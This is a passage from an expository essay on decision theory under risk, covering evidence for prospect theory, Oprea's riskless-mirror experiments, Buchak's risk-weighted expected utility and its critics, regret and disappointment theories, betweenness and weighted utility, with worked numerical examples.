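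The weakest result was the reversal of attitudes between gains and losses, which appeared in 73% of the tests across questions and countries. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices overall, but this is a generous test because the theory can also account for any choice that fits expected utility. The share of choices that fit prospect theory but not expected utility, 47%, is more informative.

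Later estimates of loss aversion broadly agree with the 1992 estimates, though its existence is better established than its size. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. An earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies of monetary gambles, cited in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), put the coefficient at only 1.31.

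Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 subjects. On a scale where 1 means no distortion, they found that the responsiveness of decision weights to probability averaged 0.68. They predict with 99% probability that a new study would find a value below 1. It is hard to predict how far below, because the known differences between studies explain only about a fifth of the variation.

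### The same pattern without risk

These findings don't show whether people want to weigh probabilities this way or simply handle numbers badly. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to find out by comparing lotteries with riskless versions of them. Subjects saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery, the subject would get the contents of one box drawn at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the subject would get the average of all the boxes, $22.50 in this example. Because a mirror has no risk, valuing it at anything but its average is a mistake whatever one's attitude to risk.

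The main experiment had 184 online subjects, who each valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. Subjects turned down mirrors that mixed boxes of gains and losses, even when the average was a sure gain. Those who deviated more in the direction of prospect theory for mirrors also tended to do so for lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concludes that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing anything with many parts, not from a taste for or against risk.

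Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, blame the confusing design of Oprea's experiment instead. Three-quarters of the subjects made at least one error on the questions that tested their understanding of the payments. Among the other quarter, the median subject valued mirrors at or near their average and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of the subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

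Confused people can give careless answers that resemble the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks at random from a list of amounts between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90% chance. They would do this for both lotteries and mirrors, which produces a correlation between the two.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) points out that the mirror result disappears only at the median. Even among subjects who made no errors, mean valuations of mirrors differ from the correct amounts in the direction of prospect theory (p < 0.001 in every task), and valuations of mirrors still correlate with those of lotteries. Oprea also argues that the questions were there to teach subjects the rules, and that errors fell sharply as subjects went along. The mean valuations show that some subjects who understood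 the rules still misvalued mirrors. But a minority of careless answers would move the mean in the same direction, so the reply does not establish that these subjects misvalued mirrors for the reason Oprea proposes.

Asking people to choose between two options avoids this problem, because random answers push the share choosing each option towards one half. They cannot create a majority for the risky option in one case and the safe option in another. According to Data Colada, George Wu ran such an experiment and found that people were more risk-seeking for unlikely gains than for likely ones when they chose between lotteries, but he found no such difference with mirrors. Oprea, however, cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Researchers still disagree about how much of the pattern remains without risk.

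### Preference or error?

Even if Oprea's result holds, it does not refute prospect theory. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that it supports the theory, because Kahneman and Tversky derived their principles from general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature, and expected them to apply without risk too. They also did not defend the pattern as rational, and wrote in 1979 that it "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea also denies rejecting prospect theory, and says there has long been ambivalence about what the theory describes.

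One possible source of the error is imprecise perception of numbers. Suppose a person grasps 10% only as "fairly unlikely" and fills in the rest from the probabilities they usually meet. Their impression will lie between 10% and a more typical probability, and their impression of 90% will be too low for the same reason. They will therefore overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, even if they have no taste for long shots. Unlike careless answering, this could happen to an attentive person, and it may be a sensible way to cope with imprecise impressions.

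Imai and colleagues review several models of this kind and the evidence for them. People who feel less sure of their own valuations respond less to differences in probability. Lists of sure amounts also tend to give more distorted weights than choices between two options, although the studies differ in other ways too. The review cites a 2024 experiment in which Oprea and Vieider showed people samples of outcomes from gambles whose probabilities the participants already knew, and the distortion disappeared. The samples contained no new information about the gambles, so a person with a settled preference for unusual weights would have had no reason to choose differently.

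The evidence thus suggests that error explains much of probability weighting. The case is weaker for loss aversion. When Oprea repeated the experiment with 113 university students, more training and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was still 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, but loss aversion was only 54% as strong. The remaining 46% could reflect a real dislike of losses, or risk may make a gamble harder to evaluate, as Oprea suggests for a similar gap in the main experiment.

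## Can it be rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes?

Prospect theory describes how people choose, and much of the behavior it describes may come from error. But someone who makes no mistakes about probabilities might still decide to give bad outcomes more weight than the probabilities alone would. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this can be rational. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, has the same form as Quiggin's rank-dependent formula, but she offers it as a standard of rational choice and applies it to the agent's own degrees of belief.

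### The formula

To value a gamble, the agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome, since it is sure to get at least that much. It then goes up through the outcomes in order. At each step it multiplies the added utility by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that outcome. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better, the value is

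REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. A convex r gets steeper as p rises, so it gives improvements over the worst outcome less weight than their probabilities. The agent is then risk-averse even if every dollar matters equally to it. A concave r makes the agent risk-seeking.

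Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, illustrates the formula with a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. For an agent whose utility is linear in dollars and whose risk function is r(p) = p², its value is

1 + (1/2)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 2 = $1.375,

while the expected value is $2. This risk function has a simple interpretation. The chance that two independent plays both reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does, so the agent values a gamble at the average it would get by playing twice and keeping the worse result. A coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth $25 to it.

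### Solving the Allais choices

Let nothing have utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility x. With r(p) = p², the four Allais options have these values:

| Option | Value | Value if x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: $1 million for sure | 1 | 1 |
| 1B: 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million, 1% nothing | 0.99² + 0.1² × (x − 1) | 0.9901 |
| 2A: 11% $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.11² | 0.0121 |
| 2B: 10% $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.1² × x | 0.0200 |

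The agent prefers 1A to 1B if 0.01 × (x − 1) is less than 0.0199, that is, if x is below 2.99. It prefers 2B to 2A if 0.01x is more than 0.0121, that is, if x is above 1.21. So the agent makes the common choices whenever x is between 1.21 and 2.99, whereas an expected utility maximizer would make them only if x were both below and above 1.1, which is impossible.

The solution works because r rises by 0.0199 between 99% and 100% but only by 0.0021 between 10% and 11%. For any risk function, the Allais choices require the first rise to be larger than the second. A convex r always meets this condition, but so does the weighting function of prospect theory, which is not convex. So the Allais choices alone do not show that a person gives extra weight to bad outcomes in general. An agent with r(p) = p² gives a 1% chance of a prize a weight of only 0.0001, so it would not buy the lottery tickets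 that prospect theory predicts people will buy.

### Beliefs, desires and a third attitude

In Buchak's account, probabilities represent an agent's beliefs, utilities represent its desires, and the risk function r represents its strategy for pursuing its goals. The strategy determines how much of a chance at something better the agent will give up to secure a higher minimum. An agent with a convex r gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but not because it expects things to go badly or regards risk as one more bad feature of an outcome.

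Two people can value every sum of money alike and agree on all the probabilities, yet one may prefer a high chance of a moderate sum and the other a small chance of a large one. Expected utility theory requires both to judge gambles by their probability-weighted average utility, but Buchak holds that its defenders must explain why this is the only rational strategy.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, also appeals to what people think on reflection. In a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, about 40% of subjects made the Allais choices, but 80% judged the reasoning behind them more logical than the reasoning for the sure-thing principle. That share fell to 50% in a second experiment that described the options in more qualitative terms. People also tend to keep their Allais preferences after hearing the argument against them, but are more willing to correct intransitive preferences.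 These findings show that people find the reasoning attractive, not that it is correct, and the drop from 80% to 50% suggests that its appeal depends on how the options are described.

In one of the commentaries, the philosopher James Joyce explains the Allais choices differently. A person offered a sure million may regard it as already theirs, so that drawing the losing ticket in 1B feels like losing a million. Joyce considers this way of thinking irrational. Buchak agrees, but replies that different people make the choices for different reasons. She cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money. Of the seven subjects with Allais preferences who explained both choices, two gave reasons like hers, two gave reasons like Joyce's and three mixed them. Seven people are too few to show which explanation is more common, but her argument requires only that some people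 reason as she describes.

### What replaces the sure-thing principle

The sure-thing principle tells an agent to ignore any event in which two options give the same result. In Buchak's theory, this principle holds only when all the gambles in question are comonotonic, meaning that the possible events have the same order from worst to best in every gamble. The Allais options are not comonotonic, because tickets 1–89 pay more than ticket 100 in 1B but less in 2A. Replacing the million on tickets 1–89 with nothing changes which tickets are the worst, so an agent that cares about the worst result has a reason to choose differently.

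Buchak states the restriction in terms of tradeoffs. An agent that values every dollar equally and has r(1/2) = 1/3 values a coin flip at the worse result plus a third of the difference between the two results. In each row below, someone offers to raise this agent's payment for heads by $10 and lower its payment for tails by $20.

| Heads / tails before | Value | Heads / tails after | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
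| $0 / $170 | $56.67 | $10 / $150 | $56.67 |
| $100 / $170 | $123.33 | $110 / $150 | $123.33 |
| $0 / $70 | $23.33 | $10 / $50 | $23.33 |
| $100 / $70 | $80.00 | $110 / $50 | $70.00 |

The agent finds the trade exactly fair as long as heads is the worse result. In the fourth row heads is the better result, and the same trade costs the agent $10. Buchak compares this to the view that one may take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the reverse. Expected utility theory rules this pattern out, because its axiom of tradeoff consistency requires an agent that accepts the trade in the first three rows to accept it in the fourth. Buchak's axiom requires such consistency only among comonotonic gambles.

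A pessimistic agent that believes heads becomes likelier when heads pays less could also show this pattern. A further axiom rules this out. If the agent would rather have the better of two prizes depend on one event than on another, it must have the same preference between those events for any other pair of prizes, whatever the rest of the gamble pays. Buchak proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy these and five other axioms, those preferences determine its probabilities and risk function uniquely, and its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

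### How much weight can the worst outcome have?

Maximin, the oldest rule of extreme caution, ranks gambles by their worst outcomes alone, so it treats two gambles with the same worst outcome as equally good even if one dominates the other. It corresponds to an r that is 0 for every probability below 1, which Buchak excludes by requiring r to always rise with probability.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, keeps this requirement but lets r range over intervals other than 0 to 1. He proves that other finite intervals produce no new preferences, because stretching or shifting r leaves every comparison between gambles unchanged. Infinite intervals do produce new preferences. With r(p) = −log(1 − p), for example, the worst outcome has infinite weight, so the agent always takes the gamble whose worst outcome is better. If the worst outcomes are equal, the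 agent compares the rest with finite weights and so still respects stochastic dominance.

Easwaran illustrates this with two gambles whose worst outcome has utility 0. One gives utility 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the other gives 2, x or 0 with probability 1/3 each. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them if x is 1, and the agent with the logarithmic r is indifferent if x is about 0.83. With r(p) = tan(πp/2), which also rises to infinity, x must be about 0.73. So two agents can both give absolute priority to the worst outcome but differ in how cautious they are about everything else. If r is infinite at both ends, the agent cannot compare a gamble with a better best outcome to one with a better worst outcome.

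These rules violate two of Buchak's axioms, which together ensure that no event has infinite weight, but they fit her basic idea that every possible improvement should count for something. An agent could therefore accept that idea and still refuse to cross the street for a $10 bill if doing so carried any chance of death, however small. Ruling out this refusal requires the continuity axioms.

### Can expected utility theory absorb the same preferences?

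One way to keep expected utility theory is to redescribe outcomes to include regret or risk. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can.

An agent that maximizes expected utility can choose exactly as Buchak's agent does if each outcome is redescribed to include the risk of the gamble it belongs to. To do this, we subtract the difference between a gamble's expected utility and its risk-weighted value from the utility of each of its outcomes. With x = 2, option 1B has an expected utility of 1.09 and a risk-weighted value of 0.9901, so the utility of each of its outcomes falls by 0.0999. The sure million involves no risk, so its utility is unchanged.

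The more familiar kind of redescription adds regret only to the losing ticket in 1B. For the agent to prefer 1A, that regret must lower utility by more than 10x − 11. If x is 2, the loss must be more than nine times the utility of a million dollars, but if x is 1.3, it need only be more than twice that utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the strategy risks making the theory trivial. If outcomes may include anything about the gamble that produced them, some description will make almost any choice consistent with the theory. The encyclopedia also notes that the theorem requires preferences over impossible objects. The agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to events, including one that gives "nothing, with regret at having passed up a sure million" to someone who never had a sure million to pass up.

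Redescription is reasonable for a person who would feel the regret. It is less convincing as a general translation of Buchak's theory, since it implies that someone who wins $5 million in 1B is worse off because they ran a risk that is already over.

### Declining free information

A drawback of giving up the sure-thing principle, as Briggs points out, is that an agent can prefer A to B while knowing that it would prefer B if it learned that some event E had happened, and also if it learned that E had not.

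Arif Ahmed, in another review of Buchak's book, gives a case where this looks plainly wrong. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and you can choose between two bets on a coin toss. Both give you Z if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, the first gives you X and the second gives you Y. It seems obvious that you should take the first bet, but Buchak's theory permits you to take the second. She accepts a dominance principle that compares options in each fully specified state, but not one that compares them in events such as "heads", which don't settle what the tickets will pay.

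The Allais choices turn this into a decision about information. An agent with r(p) = p² and x = 2 is about to choose between 1A and 1B. Someone will tell it for free whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1–89 or 90–100, unless the agent pays $1 not to be told.

| First move | What it learns | What it then takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 | nothing | 1A | $999,999 for sure |
| Listens | ticket is in 1–89 (probability 0.89) | either option | $1 million |
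| Listens | ticket is in 90–100 (probability 0.11) | 1B | $5 million with probability 10/11, otherwise nothing |

The agent decides by working backwards. If it hears that the ticket is in 90–100, 1B will be worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and 1A only 1, so it will take 1B. Listening therefore amounts to choosing 1B, which is worth 0.9901 before the news. Without the news it will take 1A, which is worth 1, so it pays to avoid the news. If its utility is linear up to $1 million, it would pay as much as $9,900. Yet it could have listened, taken 1A anyway and kept the full million. An expected utility maximizer who prefers 1A before the news still prefers it, or finds the options equal, after the news, so it has no reason to pay.

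According to Ahmed, Buchak replies that true information can mislead. If the winning ticket is number 100, the news raises the agent's probability of getting $5 million from 1B from 10% to 91%, so the agent takes 1B and gets nothing. Before hearing the news, the agent may judge this risk not worth taking. Ahmed objects that, whatever the agent hears, it will afterwards be glad, or at least not sorry, to have heard it, so it expects to disagree with its present self. Buchak accepts this but denies that either point of view is better.

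### Plans that the agent will not carry out

In a similar argument, the agent pays to switch. Suppose 1B pays $2 extra on tickets 1–89. The agent still chooses 1A at first. It then learns which group contains the winning ticket and, whichever group it is, pays $1 to switch to 1B, which it could have chosen at the start for free.

Briggs explains that this works only against a naive agent, who at each step follows the plan that looks best at the time without considering whether it will stick to that plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes 1B from the start. A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it. Resolute agents also escape the previous trap, since they can listen for free and take 1A regardless, but they must then turn down an option they have come to prefer. Buchak rejects the naive model and thinks her theory can use either of the others.

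The sophisticated agent still pays to avoid information. Buchak denies that it passes up anything better, because the plan "listen, then take 1A" is not available to an agent that knows it would take 1B. Ahmed answers that an option is available if the agent would take it if it wanted to, and that predicting a choice does not remove the alternative. He compares the agent to Charlie, who would like exactly one glass of wine but drinks none because he knows that one glass will make him want a second. Ahmed concludes that Buchak's theory has the same drawback as weakness of will.

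Wine changes what Charlie wants, but the agent in the decision tree has the same desires and attitude to risk throughout, which makes the agent's loss harder to excuse. Someone who accepts resolute choice can avoid the loss by keeping to a plan against their later preferences. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether it is rational to do that.

### Bets offered one at a time

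Joyce's second criticism concerns separate bets. Jacob values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker sells, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. A second bookmaker will buy the same bet from Jacob for 50 cents. On its own, the bet is worth only 9 cents to Jacob, and he would want at least 51 cents to sell it and be liable for the payout. If he judges each offer separately, he refuses both and misses a sure profit of 40 cents.

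Buchak replies that the value of a bet depends on what else the agent holds and expects to be offered. If Jacob knows about both offers, he compares whole plans. Taking either offer alone is worth −1 cent, taking neither is worth 0, and taking both is worth 40 cents, so he buys the bet in order to sell it. If he does not know the second offer is coming, he may miss the profit, but she sees nothing irrational in that, because he never knowingly turns it down.

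This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Jacob needs more foresight than an expected utility maximizer. A maximizer with the same linear utility values the bet at 30 cents, so they buy it for 10 cents and sell it for 50 without needing to know at the first shop what the second will offer.

### Ordinary agents in large worlds

Jacob's case illustrates a general feature of the theory. Unlike an expected utility maximizer, Buchak's agent cannot always replace part of a gamble with that part's value without changing the value of the whole. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, take a gamble that gives utility 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. With r(p) = p², it is worth 5/9. Replacing the two lower outcomes with their own risk-weighted value of 1/4 reduces the gamble's value to 4/9. Buchak therefore requires the agent to apply the formula to complete outcomes, which specify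 everything the agent cares about.

Someone who wins a million dollars may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or find unexpected happiness, so the prize is not a complete outcome. Thoma and Weisberg represent this by replacing each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², option 1A is now worth 0.887 and 1B is worth 0.900, so the agent prefers 1B. The agent still prefers 2B to 2A, so the Allais pattern disappears. Option 1A has lost much of its special appeal because it no longer guarantees a good life.

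Thoma and Weisberg then looked for versions of the theory that restore the Allais pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.2, none of the risk functions pᵏ they tried, with k from 1 to 10, did so. At 0.19, k must lie between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.1 it can lie anywhere from 2.05 to almost 2.9. But a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the agent almost certain that nothing in life will cancel out the benefit of a million dollars. The exponents are also high, since an agent with k = 2 and linear utility already refuses a coin flip to lose $100 or win $299, and one with k = 3 refuses a coin flip to lose $100 or win $699. Thoma and Weisberg argue that because the Allais choices are common, a theory should not need such special settings to explain them.

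Buchak answers partly by changing the model. She uses a ratio of 1.3 between the utilities of $5 million and $1 million, since a ratio of 2 is probably too high for most people. She also replaces the symmetric curves with skewed ones, on which a million dollars makes a very bad life unlikely but still possible, while a life without it will probably be fine and has a small chance of being great. With these changes, r(p) = p² reproduces the Allais choices for values of the spread parameter up to about 0.17. The fit still depends on strong assumptions. In her example, the life without the million has only a 0.3% chance of reaching half the utility gain that the million typically brings.

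Her other answer is that people asked about the Allais choices treat the million as final, just as people asked about a runaway trolley accept that they can't stop it by other means. The choices then reveal a kind of reasoning that her theory makes precise, whether or not that reasoning applies to real money. This answer protects the theory's account of the thought experiment but makes the theory less important in practice. Thoma and Weisberg cite Buchak's observation that, under plausible assumptions, people who follow her theory and people who maximize expected utility choose in much the same way once they take everything they care about into account. They suggest that a person who has to simplify a problem would do better to maximize expected utility, because applying Buchak's formula to a simplified problem can give the wrong answer by the formula's own standard.

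## Can regret and disappointment explain attitudes to risk?

In Buchak's theory, the agent gives an outcome more or less weight depending on its rank among the possible outcomes of the same gamble. In regret theory, the agent instead compares each outcome with what the rejected option would have yielded, and in theories of disappointment, with what the agent could expect from the gamble it chose.

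### Regret

David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. Suppose a person chooses A over B, and then learns that A pays less than B would have paid. In Loomes and Sugden's version the person gets the utility of A's payment minus an amount for regret, which grows with the gap between the two payments. If A pays more, the person gets a bonus for rejoicing instead. Such a person prefers A to B if

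p₁ × Q(u(a₁) − u(b₁)) + … + pₙ × Q(u(aₙ) − u(bₙ)) > 0

where pᵢ is the probability of state i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are what A and B pay in that state. The function Q turns a gap in utility into a weight in the decision, and gaps of equal size in opposite directions cancel out. A linear Q gives expected utility. Regret theory assumes instead that large gaps count more than proportionally, so that a gap of 20 counts more than twice as much as a gap of 10.

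This assumption can produce the whole fourfold pattern without curved utility or weighted probabilities. Let utility be linear in dollars and let Q square each gap. Someone choosing between a sure $5 and a 5% chance of $100 faces a 95% chance that the sure sum is better by $5, which counts for 0.95 × 25, or about 24, and a 5% chance that the gamble is better by $95, which counts for 0.05 × 9,025, or about 451, so they gamble. If the choice is between a sure $95 and a 95% chance of $100, the gamble gets the 24 and the sure sum gets the 451, so they take the sure sum. With losses instead of gains, both preferences reverse.

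The theory can also explain the Allais choices, but only if separate draws settle the two options in each choice. With the squared Q, a person then makes the common choices if the utility of $5 million is between about 1.06 and 1.31 times that of $1 million. If one numbered ticket settles both options, they pay the same as each other on tickets 1–89 in each choice, so the theory predicts that anyone who takes 1A will also take 2A.

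### Cycles

Because regret depends on which payments fall in the same state, regret theory allows preferences to go round in a circle. Take three gambles on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

B pays $10 more than A in two states, and A pays $20 more than B in state 3. With the squared Q, the two small gaps count for 100 each and the large one for 400, so A beats B. In the same way, B beats C because it pays $20 more in state 2, and C beats A because it pays $20 more in state 1, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes.

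A gamble can also beat one that stochastically dominates it. If each of A's payments is cut by a dollar, to $9, $19 and $29, B stochastically dominates A. But A still beats B, because A's one advantage of $19 counts for 361, while B's two advantages of $11 together count for only 242.

This seems to expose the person to a money pump, since they would pay to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extended the theory to choices among more than two options and showed that a person who follows the extended version will not keep paying until they are bankrupt. The example suggests why. If all three gambles are on offer at once, none can be best, because each makes the same payments as the next, shifted by one state.

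However, a person who avoids bankruptcy can still lose money needlessly. Gustafsson's version of the money pump, in which the agent pays once to keep what it already has, also works here. A person who holds A and expects offers of B and then C would pay $1 to keep A rather than end up with B, although they could have kept A for free by refusing both offers. As before, the person could avoid the fee by sticking to a plan.

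### Is it regret or the number of columns?

Experimenters tested regret theory by moving payments between states while keeping each gamble's probabilities the same. This often changed people's choices as the theory predicted, but moving the payments also changed how the gambles looked on the page. In an illustration with 100 tickets, gamble S gives a 30% chance of $10 and gamble R gives a 15% chance of $16.

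| Arrangement | Gamble | Tickets 1–15 | Tickets 16–30 | Tickets 31–45 | Tickets 46–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | S | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| First | R | $16 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Second | S | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Second | R | $0 | $0 | $16 | $0 |

With the squared Q, a person prefers S in the first arrangement, where R wins by only $6, and R in the second, where it wins by $16. But a table for the first arrangement needs two columns for tickets 1–30, while a table for the second needs only one. If people give a prize more weight when they see it twice, that would push them towards the same choices. The 1979 formula of prospect theory can also give a prize more weight when it is listed twice.

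Researchers can separate the two explanations by splitting a column without moving any payment. This leaves regret unchanged, so any shift in choices must come from the splitting. Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden made this kind of comparison in an experiment published in 1993. They found strong event-splitting effects and, after controlling for them, little sign of the effect that regret theory predicts. Some of the earlier support for regret theory therefore probably came from the layout of the tables.

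### Disappointment

Disappointment does not require a rejected option. In an example of Bell's from 1985, a worker who gets a $5,000 bonus will be pleased if they expected nothing and upset if they expected $10,000. In the simplest version of Bell's theory, pleasure and disappointment are proportional to the gap between the result and the gamble's expected utility. Gaps above and below an average balance out, so only the extra strength of disappointment, k, affects the gamble's value:

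value = EU − k × (expected shortfall below EU)

With linear utility, a coin flip for $100 or nothing has an expected shortfall of ½ × $50 = $25. If k is 0.4, the flip is worth $50 − 0.4 × $25 = $40. Loomes and Sugden published a similar theory in 1986, in which the feelings grow more than proportionally with the gap.

The simple version fails if disappointment is strong. With k = 2, a 1% chance of $100 is worth 1 − 2 × 0.99 = −$0.98, so the agent would pay to get rid of a free lottery ticket. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, compares outcomes with the value of the gamble itself instead of its expected utility. Gul's equation can be written as

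v = EU − β × (expected shortfall below v)

where β measures disappointment aversion. Since v appears on both sides, one has to solve for it. The coin flip falls short of v by the whole of v half the time, so with β = 2 the equation is v = 50 − 2 × ½ × v, and v is $25. The free ticket is now worth about 34 cents, because the agent expects little from it and so has little to be disappointed about.

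With more than two outcomes, we also have to work out which ones are disappointing, meaning worth less than v. One example is the gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3, with β still at 2. If only the $100 is disappointing, then v = 180 − 2 × 0.5 × (v − 100), which gives $140. This is consistent, since $200 is more than $140. If the top prize rises to $1,000, the same assumption gives $245, which is inconsistent because the $200 prize is now below v and should count as disappointing too. Counting both lower prizes as disappointing gives a consistent answer of $237.50.

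Gul proved that a positive β corresponds to the Allais pattern, and that any risk-averse agent in the theory is also disappointment-averse. An agent with β = 2 makes the Allais choices if the utility of $5 million is between about 1.11 and 1.3 times that of $1 million. If $5 million had twice the utility of $1 million, β would have to be above 9 to produce those choices. An agent with a β that high and linear utility would pay less than $9.10 for a 50% chance of winning $100.

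Gul's theory explains Rabin's small bet more easily. With linear utility, the agent accepts a 50/50 bet only if the gain is more than 1 + β times the loss. An agent with β = 0.2 therefore refuses to risk $100 for $110 at any level of wealth, but will risk $1,000 for anything above $1,200. This resembles loss aversion, except that the reference point comes from the gamble itself, not from how it is described. The theory thus cannot explain why the students in Bleichrodt and colleagues' study chose differently when only the wording changed.

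Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, found a way to calculate Gul's value without solving for it. One takes every possible reference level, works out the certainty equivalent that the gamble would have if the agent judged disappointment from that level, and keeps the lowest result. For the coin flip with β = 2, this gives:

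| Reference level | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| $0 | $50 |
| $10 | $40 |
| $25 | $25 |
| $40 | $30 |
| $100 | $50 |

The agent thus chooses like someone who has several utility functions and uses the most pessimistic one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that when an agent can choose any mixture of its options, the best choice under disappointment aversion is also best for some expected utility maximizer with a more concave utility function. To distinguish the two theories, we therefore need a pair of choices like Allais's rather than a single decision of that kind, such as how much to invest in shares.

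### Betweenness

Gul's agent violates Independence but satisfies betweenness. If it finds two gambles equally good, it does not mind letting a coin decide which one it gets. Rank-dependent agents do mind. With linear utility, a sure $25 and a coin flip for $100 are equally good both for Gul's agent with β = 2 and for Buchak's agent with r(p) = p². Letting another coin choose between them produces a 25% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of nothing. Gul's agent still values this at $25. Buchak's agent values it at

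0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = $18.75

and would pay up to $6.25 to avoid the toss.

A risk-seeking agent has the opposite problem. With r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², it values the coin flip for $100 at $75, but it values a coin toss between that flip and a sure $75 at $81.25, so it will pay to have the toss. After the toss, the agent has either the flip or the sure $75, both of which it values at $75, and it will pay again if offered another such toss.

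Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that betweenness is a compelling requirement of rationality that philosophers have overlooked, and they reject Buchak's theory partly because it violates this requirement. Her supporters can answer that mixing two gambles creates a new gamble with its own spread of results, and that an agent who cares about the whole spread has no reason to value it by its parts. They can also ask why anyone who finds betweenness compelling should not accept independence too. Independence implies that swapping one part of a mixture for an equally good part makes no difference to the mixture's value, while betweenness implies this only when the rest of the mixture is equally good too.

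One reason to treat that case separately is that the agent doesn't care how the coin lands if all the parts are equally good. Betweenness also removes one situation in which Buchak's agent would pay to avoid information. Option 1B is a mixture of a sure million and the gamble on tickets 90–100, so an agent that satisfies betweenness and prefers 1A must also prefer the million to that gamble. News about the ticket will not change its preference, so it has no reason to pay to avoid the news. But in the second Allais choice, the agent prefers 2B, knows that it would switch to 2A on hearing that the ticket is in 90–100, and will pay not to hear it. Betweenness therefore reduces the disadvantages of abandoning Independence without eliminating them.

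### Weighted utility

Betweenness allows an agent to be more or less cautious about better gambles than about worse ones. As the economist Drazen Prelec explains, the axiom amounts to the claim that departures from Independence come from a systematic link between an agent's risk aversion and the value of the gamble. The agent uses one utility function to rank small changes to gambles of the same value, but may use another for gambles that are better or worse.

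Weighted utility, which Soo Hong Chew and Kenneth MacCrimmon developed in 1979, is a simple theory of this kind. Each outcome x has a weight w(x) as well as a utility, and the value of a gamble is

[p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)]

If $0 has weight 3 and $100 has weight 1, the coin flip is worth 50/2 = $25. The theory satisfies betweenness because the value of a mixture is always a weighted average of the values of its parts. The weights cannot fall too fast as outcomes improve, or the theory would violate dominance. For example, if $0 and $50 both had weight 1 but $100 had weight 0.3, a coin flip for $100 would be worth $23.08, less than the $25 value of a coin flip for $50.

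Williamson and Bottomley adopt this formula and reinterpret it as a standard of rational choice. Besides betweenness, they want attitudes to risk to depend on the stakes. They object that both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory require risk to matter in the same way for loose change as for millions. An expected utility maximizer can be more careful with large sums, but only because its utility function is curved. Buchak's agent applies the same risk function to every bet.

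For example, two agents with linear utility might each own $100,000. One has r(p) = p², and so accepts a coin flip only if the gain is more than three times the loss, whatever the stakes. The other follows weighted utility, with w(x) = 3/(1 + x/50,000) for wealth x up to $100,000 and w(x) = 1 above that.

| Possible loss | Gain the first agent requires | Gain the second agent requires |
|---|---|---|
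| $100 | $300 | about $100.07 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The second agent is almost risk-neutral about small sums but guards against ruin, even though it values every dollar equally. It takes Rabin's small bet, so his theorem poses no problem for it, but this also means it does not describe the many people who refuse that bet.

### Do people satisfy betweenness?

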